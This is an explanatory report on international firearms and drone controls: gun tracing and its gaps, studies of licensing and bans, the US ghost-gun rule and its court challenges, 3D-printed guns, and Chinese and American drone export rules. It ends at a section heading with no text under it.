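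The United Nations' *Protocol against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (2001), known as the Firearms Protocol, binds the states that join it. They must make it a crime to manufacture or traffic guns illicitly or to remove the marks from them. Before a government licenses an export, it must check that the importing country has licensed the import. The Protocol also covers parts and ammunition, but it exempts sales between states, and the United States has never joined.

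The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), in force since December 2014, regulates international transfers of conventional arms, from pistols to warships. A government must refuse an export if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or certain war crimes. Otherwise it must assess the risk of serious abuses. The ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) counts 118 parties and 25 states that have signed but not ratified. The United States, one of the 25, announced in 2019 that it did not intend to join. Russia and India never signed.

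| Agreement | Legally binding | Marks required | How long states must keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme of Action (2001) | No | At manufacture | As long as possible |
| Firearms Protocol (2001) | On its parties | At manufacture and import | At least 10 years |
| International Tracing Instrument (2005) | No | At manufacture and, as far as possible, import | At least 30 years for manufacture, 20 for the rest |
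| Arms Trade Treaty (in force 2014) | On its parties | None | At least 10 years, for exports |

The most demanding record-keeping rules are therefore in an agreement that nobody can enforce. States do not always comply with binding agreements either. In *Status of Reporting*, a presentation for the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat, Nijs (2026) counted 94 initial reports from the 116 parties that owed one, and 23 of the 94 were not public. Only 61 per cent of the parties due to report on their 2025 imports and exports had done so by late August 2026, almost three months after the deadline.

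### Following a pistol from the police to its first buyer

Suppose that police in Kingston, Jamaica, seize a pistol that a factory in Austria made and an American company imported.

1. The police record the maker, model, calibre, serial number and any import mark. A single wrong character can lead to the wrong gun, so good photographs help.
2. Jamaica asks the United States for a trace. Under the Tracing Instrument, the request has to explain why the gun is illicit and how the police will use the answer. In the United States, such requests go to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF).
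3. If the import mark is legible, ATF staff start with the importer. Otherwise they ask the Austrian maker which company received that serial number.
4. The importer's records name a wholesaler, and the wholesaler's records name a shop, perhaps in Florida.
5. The shop finds the form that the buyer filled in at the counter. Federal law gives a dealer 24 hours to answer ATF.
6. ATF sends Jamaica the name of the first retail buyer, the date of sale and the shop.

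A buyer identified by a trace may say that he sold the pistol or that it was stolen. He may also be a straw purchaser, someone who buys a gun for a person who cannot legally buy one or wants to stay off the record. Several traced guns from one buyer in a few weeks suggest trafficking, and many from one shop suggest a careless or corrupt dealer. Investigators learn more from such patterns than from most single traces.

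The Tracing Instrument defines tracing as following weapons to "the point at which they became illicit". An American trace normally stops at the first retail sale, which may have happened years and several owners earlier.

### Where traces break

Criminals file or grind off serial numbers. Stamping a number compresses the metal beneath it, and compressed metal reacts differently to acid, so an examiner can often recover a removed number by etching the surface. Numbers engraved shallowly with a laser are harder to recover. On a pistol with a plastic frame, the number is usually on a small metal plate, which a criminal can cut out.

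Records also disappear, sometimes legally. A shop or importer that handled a gun in 2006 satisfies the Tracing Instrument if it keeps the record until 2026, but the gun may work for another fifty years. Tracing is also harder in the United States because Congress has forbidden ATF to create a central register of guns or their owners, so its staff have to contact the companies that handled a gun one by one. If a shop has closed, they search through its old files.

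Old guns may never have had a usable record. American federal law has required serial numbers on all new guns only since 1968. Army stocks cause a similar problem, because a rifle that soldiers lose or abandon drops out of the records without a sale. The Small Arms Survey's recent work on Ukraine and the Sahel describes battlefield losses and leaks from poorly guarded stores.

Private resale is the most common gap in the United States. Federal law does not require sellers who are not in the gun business to check a buyer's background or record the sale, although some states do. A pistol can therefore be resold many times after its first sale without any record.

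Cooperation between countries adds further problems. *The International Tracing Instrument*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), refers to "several persistent challenges" that have kept the instrument from working fully. These arise at every stage, from identifying the gun to sharing the result.

The best official figures come from ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* (2023), which reports that police asked the agency to trace about 1.9 million guns recovered in crimes between 2017 and 2021, and that it identified a purchaser for 77 per cent. This is a high rate for a system that relies on gun dealers' records. But it covers only guns that police submitted, in a country with an unusually large tracing service, and a successful trace finds the first buyer, who is usually not the person police caught with the gun. Privately made firearms (guns made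 or assembled outside a licensed factory) can almost never be traced because most have no serial number.

### Licensing the buyer

Tracing helps after a crime, whereas licensing is meant to keep guns from the wrong buyers. Since 1995, anyone buying a handgun in Connecticut has needed a certificate from the authorities, which requires a background check and at least eight hours of safety training. The rule applies to private sales as well as shop sales. It also makes straw purchases riskier, because the buyer has to deal with the police in person.

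*Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart, Vernick and colleagues, 2015) compared the state with a "synthetic" Connecticut, an average of other states weighted so that its gun homicide rate before the law closely matched the real one. From 1996 to 2005, Connecticut had about 40 per cent fewer gun homicides than the synthetic state. Homicides by other means showed no similar gap, which makes a general fall in violence a less likely explanation.

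Rhode Island, a small neighbour, made up most of the synthetic state used for comparison, so anything unusual about its homicides would look like an effect of Connecticut's law. McCourt, Crifasi, Stuart and colleagues (2020), in *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide*, followed Connecticut until 2017 and found a smaller reduction of 28 per cent.

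Missouri did the reverse in August 2007, when it repealed a law requiring handgun buyers to get a permit from their local sheriff. Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014), in *Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides*, compared the state's homicide rates with those of other states before and after the repeal, adjusting for unemployment, poverty, policing, imprisonment and other gun laws. Gun homicides rose to about 23 per cent above the level expected without the repeal, and other homicides did not change. They estimated 55 to 63 additional killings a year.

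Missouri also widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence in 2007. Statistical adjustment can only partly separate the effects of two laws that a state changed at the same time. The 23 per cent figure is based on death certificates through 2010, which cover only three full years after the repeal.

Still, gun homicides fell after one state adopted licensing and rose after another repealed it, and a national crime trend is unlikely to explain both changes. The main reservation is that the same Johns Hopkins University group, which favours licensing, contributed to all three studies. Nobody has alleged misconduct, but independent teams choose different comparison states and years, and those choices matter a great deal when the evidence comes from only two states.

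### Banning types of gun

From 1994 to 2004, federal law banned the sale of many new semi-automatic weapons with military features and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. When the ban expired, Texas, Arizona and New Mexico allowed such sales, but California had its own ban. *Cross-Border Spillover* (Dube, Dube and García-Ponce, 2013) used this difference to compare Mexican municipalities near border crossings into California with those near crossings into the other states, between 2002 and 2006.

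After the ban ended, homicides, especially gun homicides, rose more near the states where the weapons had become legal, and so did the number of guns that Mexican authorities seized. The researchers attributed about 240 additional deaths a year to the change. Their study period ends before December 2006, when the Mexican government began a large military campaign against drug cartels that would have overwhelmed any effect of American law.

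The study design is clever because Mexican municipalities had no influence on when the American ban ended. Its weakness is that cartels were already fighting over some of the same towns, including Nuevo Laredo, across the river from Texas, where rival groups were at war in 2005. The study controls for drug trafficking and law enforcement, but nobody measures smuggling or cartel rivalry well, and the data cover only two years after the ban ended.

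Independent evidence supports the idea that Mexican criminals depend on American shops. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that about 70 per cent of the guns that Mexico seized and submitted for tracing from 2009 to 2014 came from the United States. Mexican officials do not submit every gun, and they have more reason to submit those that look American, so the share for all seized guns may be lower. Mexico has very few legal gun shops, and the army runs them.

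After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns. The ban covered guns that people already owned, and the governments bought back roughly 650,000 guns. They also required owners to have a licence and a "genuine reason" for owning a gun, and to register every firearm.

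Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016), in *Association Between Gun Law Reforms and Intentional Firearm Deaths in Australia*, compared death rates before the reforms (1979 to 1996) and after them (1997 to 2013). Gun deaths fell by about 3 per cent a year in the first period and about 4.9 per cent a year in the second. In the 18 years up to the reforms, Australia had 13 shootings in which at least five victims died. The researchers found none between the reforms and May 2016.

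Suicides and homicides without guns, taken together, had been rising by about 2.1 per cent a year before the reforms and fell by about 1.4 per cent a year afterwards. This suggests that people did not simply switch to other methods, but also that something besides gun law was reducing violent deaths. Chapman and his colleagues therefore concluded that they could not attribute the faster fall in gun deaths to the reforms. For gun homicide alone, the change in trend was too small to distinguish from chance. The absence of mass shootings after the reforms is more striking, but such events are rare enough for chance to matter, and the absence ended in 2018, when a man in Western Australia killed six members of his family and himself. In December 2025 two gunmen, one of whom held a gun licence, killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney.

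### Supervising dealers

American gun dealers need a federal licence, but ATF has seldom been able to inspect even a tenth of them in a year. Federal law generally allows only one routine inspection of a dealer every twelve months, and the agency must show that a violation was wilful before it can revoke a licence.

Additional inspections could focus on a small share of dealers. In *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000), ATF reported that about 1.2 per cent of dealers accounted for 57 per cent of the crime guns it traced to active dealers. Some of these dealers appeared in many traces simply because they sold many guns, as a large honest dealer will, but the concentration still gives investigators a short list of places to start.

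In the late 1990s, police in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, sent undercover officers into suspect gun shops to attempt purchases that an honest dealer would refuse, such as open straw purchases. The cities then sued the dealers. *Effects of Undercover Police Stings of Gun Dealers on the Supply of New Guns to Criminals* (Webster, Bulzacchelli, Zeoli and colleagues, 2006) uses trace data to count recently sold guns that police recovered in crimes before and after the stings, and compares the three cities with others that had no stings. In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by about 46 per cent. It declined gradually in Detroit and showed no clear change in Gary.

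Arrests, lawsuits and newspaper coverage happened at about the same time, so the study cannot show which of them changed the dealers' behaviour. Its measure also depends on how consistently police submit guns for tracing, and it counts guns rather than shootings. A criminal who can no longer buy a new pistol through a friend may find a used one, perhaps at a higher price. The stings made guns harder to get, but the study does not establish that they reduced harm.

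### How RAND grades the evidence

RAND, an American research organisation, reviews studies of gun policy and grades the evidence for each effect as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. Supportive, the highest grade, requires several sound studies that agree. In the fourth edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* (2024), RAND found supportive evidence that laws on storing guns away from children reduce deaths among young people and that stand-your-ground laws increase gun homicides. The stand-your-ground finding adds to the doubt about Missouri, because the state loosened its self-defence law in the same year it dropped permits.

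RAND did not give its top evidence grade to either purchaser licensing or assault weapons bans as a way of reducing homicide. It found moderate evidence that dealer background checks reduce gun homicides. In a separate review of Australia's reforms, RAND judged the best evidence consistent with reductions in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, though other causes remain possible.

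These grades measure how much good research exists, not how well a policy works. A law that only a few states have adopted or repealed can produce only a few natural experiments, however effective it is. The evidence suggests that licensing is more likely to reduce deaths than to do nothing, but the estimates of 28 and 40 per cent are too uncertain to predict the effect in another state.

### New guns and old guns

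All these measures act mainly on new guns, which pass from a factory or importer to a licensed shop before reaching the public. The United States has tens of thousands of licensed gun businesses, too many to form a chokepoint, but each can lose its licence, so a gun is easiest to control at the retail sale. Once sold, it can circulate for decades.

The Small Arms Survey estimated in 2018 that American civilians owned about 393 million guns. If shops sold 15 million new ones a year and nobody discarded any, then after ten years 150 million of 543 million guns, or about 28 per cent, would have been sold under the new rules. If criminals drew their guns at random from the whole stock, even perfect control of new sales would miss almost three-quarters of the guns they obtained.

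Guns used in crime tend to be newer than the stock as a whole. In ATF's data for 2017 to 2021, police recovered a little under half of the traced guns within three years of sale. On the assumptions above, guns that new would make up only about a tenth of the stock. This comparison exaggerates the difference because new guns are easier to trace, but it helps explain how pressure on a few dealers in Chicago could have an effect so quickly.

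The guns already in a country and the country's borders therefore affect what it can expect from licensing. Australia combined its rules for buyers with a buyback of existing guns, and because it is an island with little gun manufacturing, it could monitor imports. Some of Connecticut's neighbouring states have looser laws. Mexico has strict laws but shares a long border with the United States, where guns are easy to buy.

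### What the United Nations has done about new designs

The Programme of Action and the Tracing Instrument assume that a gun comes from a factory and has one durable part that identifies it. Guns made on home 3D printers don't come from a factory, and plastic frames weaken the assumption of a durable identifying part. Modular guns weaken it too, because their owners can swap barrels and other components between calibres and may end up with mismatched numbers on one weapon.

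States took up these changes at the fourth review conference of the Programme of Action, in New York in June 2024. They adopted the final document by consensus, according to the official United Nations report (2024). Reaching Critical Will's *Small arms review conference ends with consensus-ish adoption of outcome document* (2024) gives the campaigners' more guarded view. *Small Arms Monitor, Vol. 12, No. 2*, also from Reaching Critical Will, reports that states were still divided in the last days over ammunition, aid to poorer countries and a proposal for a technical expert group.

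They did create the expert group, which meets alongside the biennial meetings in 2026 and 2028. It must agree by consensus on recommendations about polymer guns, modular guns and illicit 3D printing, which states will consider in 2028, or in 2030 at the latest. *Open-Ended Technical Expert Group (OETEG)*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists earlier UN work on the same developments: a 2014 report by the Secretary-General and a 2015 meeting of government experts.

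The group first met on 4 and 5 June 2026, under Michael Imran Kanu, Sierra Leone's ambassador to the UN. It produced a summary by the chairman, which he issued on his own responsibility, and no agreed recommendations. A transcript from the United Nations (2026) shows how practical much of the discussion was:

- To make erased numbers easier to recover, makers could stamp or cut the serial number into the main part of the gun and use lasers only for other marks. The experts reported inconsistent practice on how deep the mark must be.
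- For modular guns, some states wanted each manufacturer to designate one "primary control component", whose number would be the only one in national databases. Delegates disagreed about marking the other parts.
- For 3D-printed guns, the ideas included software that stops a printer from making gun parts, better training for customs officers, and laws against sharing the design files.

Some states warned against diverting resources from fighting ordinary trafficking to tackling 3D-printed guns, and the evidence supports them. UNIDIR's *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026) describes rapid growth in printed guns since 2020 but places them "on the periphery of the illicit arms spectrum".

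The wider biennial meeting ended on 5 June in a dispute that had little to do with guns. The *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026), from the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi International, describes the proceedings as mostly constructive until the United States and Iran objected to the final text. Iran opposed references to trafficking by sea, which it thought went beyond the Programme of Action. The United States objected to language on gender, capacity building and technology transfer, among other subjects. Both wanted votes on individual paragraphs, which the meeting refused by 94 votes to 3, with 24 abstentions. It then adopted the whole document by 128 votes to 1, with one abstention. The United States afterwards dissociated itself from about a dozen paragraphs.

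The American objection to technology transfer could matter more than the wording of the document. Many of the states with the worst trafficking cannot afford to buy and maintain digital registers, marking machines and equipment for recovering erased numbers. The United States said that the Programme of Action created no commitment to supply such technology and that states should carry out their obligations without continuing help from donors.

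The Small Arms Survey's *Annual Report 2025* is pessimistic about the system as a whole. Its director, Mark Downes, writes of "a widening gap between commitment and implementation" and warns that demand from current wars is spreading weapons to armed groups in several regions. He also argues that many governments outside the Arms Trade Treaty know it well and have decided that it does not serve their security, so more publicity would not change their minds.

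Downes is more hopeful about regional cooperation. Caribbean governments have pooled their data and now know more about how guns reach them. Guns account for as much as 86 per cent of homicides in parts of the region, and traffickers bring most of the guns by sea, particularly from the United States. Many were first sold in shops under American supervision, so a Caribbean government can trace a pistol to the shop but has to rely on American authorities to act against the dealer.

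## Controlling the parts of guns and drones

Marking and licensing rules apply when a gun leaves a factory or is sold in a shop. A buyer who receives the gun in parts and finishes it at home can avoid both. Some governments have therefore regulated an essential part as though it were the whole gun. They have tried something similar with drones, which anyone can order online.

The method has five steps:

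1. List the parts that the item needs in order to work.
2. Find one that is hard to make or replace and has few other uses. A rule on ordinary screws would burden every hardware shop.
3. Define the part in law. The definition has to settle how unfinished a part can be and still count, because a seller can always leave out the last stage of the work.
4. Attach duties to it, such as a serial number, a background check or an export licence.
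5. Keep track of what police or soldiers recover, and revise the definition when designs change.

When controls on a part fail, the usual cause is redesign. Once the law attaches duties to a part, people have a reason to sell it unfinished, make it themselves or design the item to work without it. Authorities then recover fewer of the regulated version and more of a close substitute, and a government that counts only the regulated version will think it has succeeded.

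### Why American law regulates the frame or receiver

A 1938 federal law covered every part of a firearm. Officials found it impractical to control each small piece, so Congress narrowed the definition in the Gun Control Act of 1968. *In Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Supreme Court Missed an Opportunity*, a commentary from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, quotes the narrower definition, which covers weapons that fire a projectile by means of an explosive, weapons that "may readily be converted" to do so, and "the frame or receiver of any such weapon".

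The frame of a pistol or the receiver of a rifle is a good place for a serial number, because every gun has one and owners seldom replace it, whereas they may wear out several barrels. But the barrel is harder to make, because it has to contain the pressure of the shot. A pistol frame takes so much less strain that factories have moulded frames from plastic since the 1980s. Congress attached its controls to the part that best identifies a gun, and the fact that another part is harder to make mattered little while nearly all guns came from factories.

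For decades ATF, the federal firearms agency, held that a piece of metal or plastic became a frame or receiver only after its maker had done certain finishing work. Companies began to sell pieces without that work done, which the trade called "80 per cent" frames, a term with no legal meaning. Some sold the piece in a kit with all the other parts and the tools to finish it. Since nothing in the kit was legally a firearm, the kit carried no serial number and the seller ran no background check. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* describes two shootings in September 2018 with pistols made from such kits, one at a workplace in Middleton, Wisconsin, and one at the San Ysidro border crossing in San Diego.

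### The 2022 rule and *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

ATF changed its position in a rule that took effect on 24 August 2022. The rule treats a parts kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun, and treats an unfinished frame or receiver as a finished one if the buyer can readily complete it. Sellers of these products need a federal licence and must add serial numbers, keep records and check buyers' backgrounds. A licensed dealer who takes in a gun without a serial number must add one. People may still make a gun without a serial number for their own use, unless state law forbids it.

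Most of the rule depends on the word "readily". According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), ATF weighs eight factors, including the time, skill, equipment and expense needed to finish the piece, and the list is open-ended. The agency chose a flexible test because companies could easily evade a fixed one, for example by selling frames with two holes if the law regulated frames with three.

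Gun owners and kit companies sued, arguing that ATF had gone beyond the 1968 Act. A federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, agreed, and an appeals court largely upheld his ruling. On 26 March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by seven votes to two, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, noted that in ordinary speech people call an unfinished manuscript a novel, and a box of IKEA parts a table, when its purpose is clear. The 1968 Act itself counts a starter pistol as a weapon even though it can't fire a bullet until someone converts it. Gorsuch's example was a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which a person who had never seen it before had turned into a pistol in 21 minutes. He applied the same reasoning to some unfinished frames. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that Congress could have regulated parts easily converted into a frame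 but had chosen not to.

Both sides cited the history of the 1968 Act. The Federalist Society's commentary expands on Thomas's point that Congress has had more than fifty years to add kits and unfinished parts to the definition and has repeatedly declined. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal legal group that filed a brief supporting the rule, replies that Congress rewrote the definition in 1968 because manufacturers were looking for ways to sell guns while escaping regulation. The text of the Act supports the majority on complete kits, since a kit has almost no use except to build a gun. It is less clear about a single unfinished piece of plastic.

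ATF's victory was also narrower than the vote suggests. The challengers attacked the whole rule, so the government only had to show that the Act covers some of the products in question. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) describes the holding this way, and Howe's *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* notes that the justices left room for later challenges over particular products.

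### Where the rule stands

A challenge of that kind succeeded in August 2026. The challengers were Defense Distributed, a Texas company known for publishing designs for 3D-printed guns, and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The case went back to Judge O'Connor, who ruled on constitutional grounds that the Supreme Court had not considered. He found that two central provisions of the rule violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms and were too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

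Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required the government to show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition of regulation. ATF's lawyers cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor answered that those laws dealt with accidental explosions and defective products, while ATF wanted to help police trace guns and to keep them from people barred from owning them. He added that private gun-making had been common in early America. He also held that the eight factors were too vague, because they left people guessing when a piece of metal or plastic became a firearm and gave the agency too much discretion.

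The objection to vagueness applies to almost any control on parts. Sellers can get around a precise definition by leaving just enough work undone, but a flexible definition leaves them unsure what is legal. Courts in most other countries would probably tolerate more flexibility, since few constitutions protect gun ownership.

TechSpot reports that the ruling protects only Defense Distributed and the foundation's present and future members, and only for four of the company's products: a pistol frame, a build kit, an unfinished receiver and a grip module. It does not cancel the rule nationwide, but anyone can join the foundation, so the protected group can grow. Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun*, adds that the ruling raises constitutional questions for state rules on printers.

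Four days after O'Connor's decision, a federal appeals court in San Francisco dismissed a lawsuit from the opposite side, brought by California and the gun control group Giffords. They had complained that ATF treated an unfinished receiver for an AR-15 rifle as a firearm only if the seller included tools or jigs (guides for cutting), even though a buyer could order the tools separately. A lower court had found this interpretation arbitrary in 2024. *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords 'ghost guns' challenge* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the appeals judges ruled 3–0 that neither plaintiff had shown that the policy harmed it. The judges called it speculation that wrongdoers would exploit the gap. Their ruling left the policy in place without deciding whether ATF's interpretation was correct.

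The Trump administration had defended the rule in court despite its support for gun rights. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026) reported on 23 August that the administration was considering whether to appeal the Texas decision.

### Whether the rule reduced the number of guns

The number of privately made firearms that police recovered and reported to ATF rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023. California's Department of Justice keeps a separate count, which Campus Safety's *What Are Ghost Guns and Are They Being Used in School Shootings?* reproduces.

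| Year | Privately made firearms reported to ATF | Of which conversion devices | California's own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | not given | 326 |
| 2018 | 2,648 | not given | 687 |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 1,572 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 5,490 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 10,877 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 10,098 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 8,340 |

ATF attributes part of the national rise to police officers learning to recognise these guns and submit them for tracing. It also believes that its figures omit many recovered guns. Even at their peak in 2023, privately made firearms accounted for only about 5 per cent of the 515,121 trace requests ATF received, up from 0.5 per cent in 2017.

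ATF's total was flat between 2022 and 2023, but it includes conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. Reports of these doubled, while the rest of the count fell from 24,308 to 21,674, or about 11 per cent. The split is approximate because another ATF table classes fewer items as conversion devices, but the fall suggests that homemade guns had stopped increasing in the first full year after the rule took effect.

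Conversion devices show that even a strict rule on parts can fail to make them scarce. Federal law treats each device as a machine gun, even when it is not attached to anything, which is about as strict as American gun law gets. Police can seize one without a court having to decide whether it is finished, and it is easy to prosecute someone who has one. But the devices are small and cheap, and people can print them. Reports of them still rose almost ninefold in four years.

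California offers the best evidence that a rule's effect depends on whom it applies to. From July 2018 the state required people who built their own guns to obtain serial numbers for them. Few criminals would comply, and the state's count of recovered homemade crime guns rose from 687 that year to 10,877 in 2021. In 2022 California banned the sale of unfinished frames and receivers without serial numbers, at about the time the federal rule took effect. The count then fell for the first time since record-keeping began, and by 2023 it was 23 per cent below the peak. The Trace (2024), a newsroom that covers gun violence, found that recoveries of other crime guns had declined much less, so a general fall in crime or policing is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

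The state and federal rules came within two months of each other, so nobody can separate their effects. Cities were also suing kit companies. In 2023 Polymer80, the largest seller, agreed to pay Los Angeles $5 million and to stop selling kits in California without background checks. Everytown (2025), a gun control group that claims some credit for these lawsuits, reports that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Times of San Diego (2025) reports that San Diego County recovered 129 privately made guns in 2024, down from 210 the year before.

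Everytown's figures also show redesign, with recoveries of 3D-printed guns in 20 large cities rising by nearly 1,000 per cent over five years. The starting number was small, so printed guns are far from replacing all the kits, but a printed frame serves the same purpose as an unfinished one and has no seller for ATF to license.

### Printed guns and what they are made of

Outside the United States, most police forces publish little about printed guns. Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, therefore collected 186 cases from news reports, police announcements, social media and a few personal contacts, dating from 2014 to August 2023. The annual number stayed in single digits until 2020 and then rose sharply. They sorted the weapons into three types, according to how much of each gun came from a printer:

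- Printed frames or receivers that the maker had completed with ordinary factory parts appeared in 87 cases.
- Hybrids, which combine printed parts with unregulated hardware such as metal tubes and springs, appeared in 64. A single design accounted for 46 of them.
- Almost entirely printed guns appeared in only 14. They are less reliable and wear out sooner.

Some cases involved several types, and 14 reports were too vague to classify. Many other cases involved printed conversion devices or accessories for ordinary guns.

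The type of printed gun depended on the country's law. In the United States, which regulates only the frame or receiver, makers printed that part and bought the rest legally. Germany and Switzerland also control barrels and breeches, and Britain requires official approval for any component of a printed gun. Hybrids were the most common type in Europe and Oceania. This is strong evidence that makers redesigned guns to avoid controlled parts. But factory parts are scarcer in countries with few legal guns, so hybrids might dominate there even if the law controlled only the frame.

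The cases come mostly from rich countries whose police and newspapers publish in the languages the researchers searched. Canada had about 0.10 cases per 100,000 people and the United States 0.02. Printed guns may be more attractive where shops sell fewer pistols, but the difference could equally arise because Canadian police issue more press releases.

Of the 186 cases involving these guns, 164 were seizures and only eight included a shot, some of them accidental. The researchers caution that police may not disclose some incidents. Four sellers in Europe asked between €900 and €2,500 for the most common hybrid, less than the average dark-web price of a factory-made submachine gun. One American handed in printed guns and parts at a buyback and boasted of receiving $21,000 in gift cards for about $50 of material. The organisers then changed their rules.

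UNIDIR counts at least 52 incidents in which extremists engaged with 3D-printed weapons between January 2017 and August 2025. It links most printed guns to organised crime and drug trafficking. It also describes a strong shift towards designs that need no regulated parts.

A legislature can extend the list of regulated parts, as Germany and Switzerland did long before 3D printing became common. This makes a reliable gun harder to build, because the parts that bear the most pressure are the hardest to print. But it adds paperwork for every owner who replaces a worn barrel, and it does not restrict the metal tubes sold by builders' merchants. In February 2026, the European Commission proposed harmonising penalties across the European Union, including five years in prison for possessing illicit firearms, components or ammunition.

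Ammunition is the one thing every gun design needs, so controls on it apply to printed, kit-built and factory-made guns alike, including those sold decades ago. Most European countries require a licence to buy it, whereas American federal law requires no background check. California has checked buyers since 2019, and gun owners have fought the rule in court. Such controls are still a modest obstacle, because a shooting may take only a few rounds and a licensed friend can buy them. Large private stocks also weaken any new rule, particularly in the United States.

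### Why missile rules miss small drones

Governments began to control drones before consumers could buy them, and the rules still reflect the aircraft that officials had in mind then. Seven industrial countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement, in 1987, and it now has 35 members. The founders wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon, so they set the main limit at a payload of 500 kg, about the weight of a simple warhead, and a range of 300 km. Members have agreed to refuse almost all exports of rockets and unmanned aircraft that exceed both figures (Category I). Those that can fly 300 km with a smaller load generally belong to Category II, and each government decides on their export case by case.

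| Drone | Approximate payload | Approximate range | Treatment under the original limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper (United States) | 1,700 kg | 1,850 km | Category I |
| Shahed-136 (Iran) | 50 kg | up to 2,000 km | Category II |
| Small attack drone of the kind common in Ukraine | 1–3 kg | 10–20 km | Not covered |
| DJI Mavic 3 camera drone (China) | A few hundred grams | 30 km | Not covered |

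Limits low enough to cover a camera drone would also cover toys and farm sprayers. Iran, which designed the Shahed, and China are not members of the Missile Technology Control Regime. China's absence has already loosened the regime. When the United States refused to sell large armed drones to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, China sold them its own. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km/h as part of the less restricted Category II, whatever their payload. Gheorghe describes the same kind of competition among sellers in the nuclear market.

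The Wassenaar Arrangement, which also covers encryption, has a lower threshold. It lists drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h. DJI advertises that the Mavic 3 can fly for 46 minutes and resist wind of up to 12 metres a second (43.2 km/h), which puts it just below the wind threshold, whether or not the company planned it.

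### China's hold on drone components

Controls on parts looked more promising than controls on whole drones because so many of the parts come from China. DJI, based in Shenzhen, makes roughly 70 per cent of the world's civilian drones by most estimates, and Chinese factories dominate the supply of small motors, batteries, flight controllers and cameras. Only the Chinese government can restrict these goods at the source.

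On 1 September 2023, China began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers, radio equipment and anti-drone systems. Its Commerce Ministry also placed some consumer drones under temporary control and forbade exporters to ship any civilian drone that they knew was meant for military use. A year later it lifted the temporary controls, added more infrared and navigation equipment to the list, and kept the ban on exports for military use.

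China says it supplies weapons to neither side in the war in Ukraine, but its companies have shipped far more drones and drone parts directly to Russia than to Ukraine. The *New York Times* reported that in the first half of 2023, before the licensing rules, Chinese companies shipped at least $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia and little more than $200,000 worth to Ukraine. In May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that China had stopped selling Mavics to Ukraine while Russia could still get them. The *Washington Post* found in Chinese customs data that in August 2025 China exported 528,000 km of fibre-optic cable to Russia and about 116 km directly to Ukraine. Both armies use the cable to steer drones that radio jamming cannot stop. Ukrainian companies also buy through European middlemen, so direct shipments understate what they receive.

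China showed how strong its position was in October 2024, when it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, over sales to Taiwan. Skydio lost its only battery supplier, so it rationed customers to one battery per drone and expected no new supplier until the following spring. Its drones were expensive and its buyers included armies and police forces, yet the lack of one fairly simple part held up the product for months.

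### American restrictions on foreign drones

The United States has restricted government purchases of Chinese drones because officials worry that the drones could send data to Beijing and that the armed forces would lose their supply in a war. Since 2019 Congress has barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones, or drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or control software. In 2020 the Commerce Department restricted American exports to the Chinese drone maker DJI, but the company kept releasing new models. A 2023 law extended the purchasing ban to other federal agencies and, two years later, to purchases made with federal grants.

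The widest measure came in December 2025, when the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new drone models and new critical components made in any foreign country. Drones contain radios, so companies need the commission's approval to sell them in the United States. Americans could keep flying the drones they had, and shops could keep selling models already approved. In January 2026 the commission exempted drones for a year if the Pentagon had vetted them or they had enough American content.

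These rules are meant more to build a domestic industry than to stop anyone from obtaining drones. Prices give some idea of how hard Chinese parts are to replace. In its Drone Dominance programme, the Pentagon planned to pay about $5,000 each for its first 30,000 small attack drones and hoped to pay $2,300 each on larger orders. Ukrainian units were paying around $500 for drones with Chinese parts, though wages and military specifications account for some of the difference.

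### How Ukraine and Russia found substitutes

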